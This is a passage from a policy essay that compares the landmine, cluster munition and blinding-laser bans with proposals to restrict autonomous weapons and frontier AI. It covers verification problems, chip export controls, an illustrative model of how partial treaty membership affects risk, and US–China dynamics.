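Their deaths also support the part of Rosert and Sauer's argument that still stands, which is that autonomous weapons leave no characteristic injury. A surgeon in Cambodia who saw a missing foot could usually guess that a landmine was the cause, and hospital records helped reveal the crisis. Shrapnel from an autonomous drone makes the same wounds as shrapnel from any other drone. Specialists had to study the wreckage to establish what had happened, and few attacks will be studied that closely. Official casualty figures for autonomous weapons may therefore stay low even if the real number rises.

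The case is also weaker evidence for a ban than it first appears, because a human pilot can fly a drone into a wall too. The deaths therefore do not show that autonomy made the attack more dangerous. Campaigners against the M-85 submunition could compare its failure rate with the one the manufacturer had promised. Nobody has published comparable data for autonomous drones.

Victims may not be essential to a ban, however, since the ban on blinding lasers succeeded with almost none. Rosert and Sauer think it succeeded partly because people can easily imagine going blind, and people in every society know what blindness means. They suggest arguing just as directly that letting autonomous weapons decide who dies violates human dignity. Better sensors would not resolve that objection, although they might well resolve the objection that the weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

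The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but Rosert and Sauer found that it also made the problem sound like science fiction and helped opponents call the talks premature. Advocates of limits on superintelligence face a worse version of this problem. The catastrophe they fear has no victims yet, few people can picture it, and it might leave no survivors to negotiate a treaty. They have to persuade governments by argument, as the ICRC did on blinding lasers, but the danger they describe is much less familiar than blindness.

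### A champion state and a critical mass

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against moving talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW. They counted 30 member states in favour of a ban, mainly from the global South and only one, Austria, from the European Union. That was well short of the third of all states that Finnemore and Sikkink's theory requires, and too few of the 30 were influential. No state had emerged as a champion of the ban either. Sweden and France had led on lasers, Canada on mines and Norway on cluster munitions, but Canada and Norway had said relatively little about autonomous weapons.

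The count of 30 states that wanted a ban is long out of date. Automated Decision Research listed 130 states in September 2026, about twice the one-third threshold, but those states support a binding instrument of some kind, which might mostly regulate. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted at the November conference might be a fairer comparison, and that is still about three times as many as the original 30.

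The supporters are also more influential than they were. France, Germany and Italy now back a strict negotiating mandate, and Norway has signed a joint paper in favour of negotiations. Løvold quotes Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, calling for "effective rules that preserve meaningful human control". A defence minister's support is valuable because resistance to earlier campaigns usually came from defence ministries. Rosert and Sauer note that Norway's 2006 invitation followed a declaration by only 25 states, and that the invitation worked because those states included several European middle powers. An autonomous weapons treaty now has the support of those middle powers and many more states.

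Of Rosert and Sauer's reasons for staying in the CCW, only the lack of a champion still applies, though several governments have taken on parts of that role. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a forum in New York, co-sponsored by six governments, where ministers and UN officials called for treaty talks. But they wanted the talks to begin at the CCW's November conference rather than in a separate process. Rosert and Sauer preferred to reform the CCW by introducing majority voting.

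The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had no government willing to do what Canada did for the landmine ban, which was a bigger problem than the campaign's size. By 1996 the landmine campaign had 600 organisations in over 40 countries, according to Horowitz and Macdonald. Rosert and Sauer counted 160 organisations in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2020, spread over 66 countries.

A treaty on frontier AI also lacks a champion, although Norway and Finland have led an appeal. A government with no frontier developer cannot lead by example the way Canada did when it gave up its own mines.

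### Whether anyone can check compliance

The landmine and cluster munition treaties work with fairly light verification, partly because their members did not need to trust each other very much. A secret stock of mines would not have let one member defeat another. Governments will want more proof that their rivals have given up a weapon when that weapon is more valuable.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed five international arrangements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. It concluded that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification because AI is strategically valuable. Its clearest cautionary example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that defectors later exposed.

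Inspections do not always find violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities, but an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The agency's inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Verification also lasts only as long as governments consent to it. Under the first START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, each country kept inspectors around the clock at certain sites in the other. Russia stopped inspections under the successor treaty in August 2022.

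Autonomous weapons are very difficult to identify before an attack, because a drone that can choose its target may look the same to an inspector as a remotely piloted one. There may be evidence afterwards. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators in Ukraine recovered an Nvidia module from the wreckage, with object-recognition software that they could read because nobody had encrypted it. A more careful army would encrypt it. Finding the software also does not prove that the drone was using it during the attack.

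Training a frontier model is easier to check than running one. Training takes thousands of advanced chips, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and inspectors could compare satellite images, power supplies and sales records. Barnett is more worried about what happens after developers have trained a dangerous model. Training requires at least 10,000 processors, but a few are enough to run the trained model. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers make many copies during training.

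A government could delete every copy it had of an AI model and still be unable to prove it, because verifiable deletion is, in Barnett's words, "an unsolved problem". Members of the Mine Ban Treaty could blow up their stocks in front of witnesses, and buying new mines would take time and money. An AI treaty would have to stop models from being trained, because disarmament afterwards might be impossible to verify.

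Secrecy is another obstacle. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the biological weapons treaty because it feared exposing proprietary information. AI companies and the operators of military data centres have at least as much to protect.

### What partial membership achieves

A treaty without the great powers can do some good if harm falls with each state that joins. Suppose ten states each cause 100 mine casualties a year. If seven join a ban and stop causing casualties, the annual total falls from 1,000 to 300, even though the other three ignore the ban.

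Suppose five AI developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If three developers stop, the risk from the remaining two is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent. If no state that joins has a developer, all five continue and the risk stays at about 23 percent no matter how many governments sign.

These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The table also shows what happens if the treaty changes the behaviour of the developers outside it:

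| Who stops | What the others do | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Five developers continue at 5% each | 23% |
| Three developers | Two continue at 5% each | 10% |
| Three developers | Two become more careful, at 2.5% each | 5% |
| Three developers | Two take over the others' staff and customers and take more risks, at 12% each | 23% |
| States without a developer | Five continue at 5% each | 23% |

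The fourth row shows the main danger of partial membership. If each remaining developer's risk rises from 5 to 12 percent, the whole benefit disappears. Mines offer no close parallel, since Canada's decision to stop laying them did not lead Russia to lay more.

The model also assumes that the risks are independent, but developers use similar methods, so the same flaw might appear in all their AI systems. In the extreme case, the methods are either safe or dangerous for every developer, and the total risk is 5 percent whether five developers continue or two. A treaty would then reduce the risk only if every developer joined.

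If the 5 percent is an annual risk, two developers accumulate as much risk in two and a half years as five do in one. A partial treaty would then give researchers more time, which is valuable mainly if they use it to make AI safer.

The mine example is too optimistic in one respect, because some states cause more harm than others, and those that expect to use a weapon are the least likely to give it up. In 2025, 927 of the 1,063 recorded cluster munition casualties, or 87 percent, were in Ukraine, and neither Ukraine nor Russia belongs to the cluster munition treaty. If the three states outside the imaginary mine ban had caused 870 of the 1,000 casualties, the seven that joined would have prevented only 130.

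Still, those 130 people would be safe whatever the outsiders did. Canada can make one country safer by clearing a minefield there, even if another army lays mines elsewhere. A partial AI treaty does not give its members that assurance, because a catastrophe that crosses borders would hit members and non-members alike.

### Stigma, chips and growing coalitions

Supporters of a treaty without the great powers expect it to influence countries that don't join. In the model, stigma would make the remaining developers more careful, as in the row where the risk falls to 5 percent. The earlier treaties give only limited support for this hope, because countries outside them rarely continued to show restraint during a major war.

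AI companies may be more sensitive to disapproval than armies are, because they need customers, staff and investors. But their customers also like the product, and Barnett expects people to become more dependent on AI and perhaps to support its further development, whereas hardly any voters depended on landmines. Because training takes place out of sight, stigma would probably affect which models companies release more than which ones they build.

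Control of the chip supply could do more. According to Barnett, a small number of factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips, and only a handful of suppliers provide the memory and machines they need. A government with no AI developer could still matter if its country had one of those suppliers, as the Netherlands does. Dutch membership could reduce the number of developers in the model, while adding fifty countries without chips or developers would not.

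The drone in Zaporizhzhia shows one limit of this method. Someone obtained Nvidia's minicomputer even though it is not on sale in Russia. But a drone needs only one such device, while training a frontier model would require smuggling at least 10,000 chips that are more powerful. Export controls that let through enough devices to supply a drone factory might still prevent large training runs.

Chips already in use are harder to control than new ones. Barnett warns that smuggled chips leave few records, that armies may refuse to open their data centres to inspectors, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips first. Stockpiling is a serious risk for a treaty with a public deadline. Axworthy's deadline gave governments 14 months to decide whether to sign, and under a similar deadline for AI they could spend that time buying hardware.

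Supporters also hope that a small coalition will grow, as the Mine Ban Treaty did, from 122 signatories to 166 members, before the five withdrawals. But adding states without a developer leaves the fifth row of the table at 23 percent, unless those states bring control over chips or enough economic pressure to influence the states with developers. Finnemore and Sikkink's model also requires critical states to join, and for frontier AI there may be only two.

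Barnett expects a coalition to grow in the other direction, with the United States and China agreeing first and then bringing in their allies. This would become harder if more countries developed frontier AI or if fewer countries followed either power. The middle-power design aims to create a bloc that follows neither. Such a bloc might put pressure on Washington and Beijing, but it could also give them more governments to satisfy before they could agree.

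### Conditions that favour limits on AI

Some conditions are better for AI than they were for landmines. Leading AI developers have asked for slower development, which landmine manufacturers never did. If a company's own scientists say its product may be dangerous, a government can hardly dismiss the concern as ignorant. Developers' support would also help with verification, since they know best what inspectors should look for.

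But companies that favour rules in general may still fight the particular rules that governments propose. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against attempts at regulation, and notes that the people who run them tend to be those who believe most in AI's benefits. One company has apparently already funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. The developers' appeals are therefore much stronger evidence of danger than of willingness to accept a treaty.

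AI's small number of producers is a more dependable advantage. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and any of them could do so in a simple workshop. Only a few companies, most in the United States and China, develop frontier AI, so inspectors would have far fewer places to visit and negotiators fewer governments to persuade. But the small number is also a drawback for the Ottawa method, which was good at bringing in dozens of medium-sized owners, a group that hardly exists in frontier AI.

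The great powers also share the danger from AI. A catastrophic AI system built in the United States could harm China, and vice versa. Mines in Angola threatened neither country, so both governments could refuse to join the mine ban without putting their own populations at risk. The closest precedent among the bans is the laser protocol. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust.

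A shared danger leads to restraint only if both governments believe in it. Leaders who think nobody could control a superintelligence have a selfish reason to stop and to help stop others. But if they think whoever builds it first could control it, they have a reason to go faster, for fear that a rival will get there before them. The two governments may also disagree about this. Evidence about whether developers can control advanced models might therefore do more to bring about an agreement than more signatures on an appeal.

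### Money and time

No industry comparable to AI's depended on the future of landmines. Barnett observes that companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. A limit on training would reduce the value of those data centres, giving everyone who paid for them a reason to oppose it. As businesses and armies come to rely on AI, the immediate drawbacks of a limit will also be easier to see than the risks it prevents.

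The pace of development may be an even greater problem. The Ottawa process was exceptionally fast, but nearly 29 months passed between Axworthy's invitation and the treaty's entry into force. By Barnett's lowest estimate, the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would be a factor of about 14 over the same period. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train at the start would take about 7 × 10²³ at the end, so a limit of 10²⁴ would no longer prohibit it.

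At the highest estimate of a sixtyfold gain, the factor would be almost 20,000. Such a rate may not last two years, but even at the low estimate, negotiators could not simply fix a number and spend two years collecting ratifications. They would need a technical body like the one in MIRI's draft, and governments would have to agree in advance to accept its later decisions.

Delay is also riskier with AI than it was with mines. Each year without a landmine treaty meant more victims and more land to clear, but governments could still ban the weapon later and remove what their armies had laid. Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model and the spread of better algorithms almost impossible to reverse. The influence of AI companies and the refusal of governments to accept inspections are reversible, at least in principle, but that change might come too late, and nobody can say in advance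 when it will be too late. Barnett proposes starting with measures that do not stop development, such as tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated.

Barnett's employer wants development halted, so this urgency is unsurprising, and people who expect slower progress or smaller risks will see less need for it. But AI's advantages over mines do seem temporary. Chip production may spread, more countries may develop frontier models, and companies that now ask for rules may stop as the money at stake grows. While these advantages last, they favour an agreement between the United States and China far more than a treaty that begins without those two countries.
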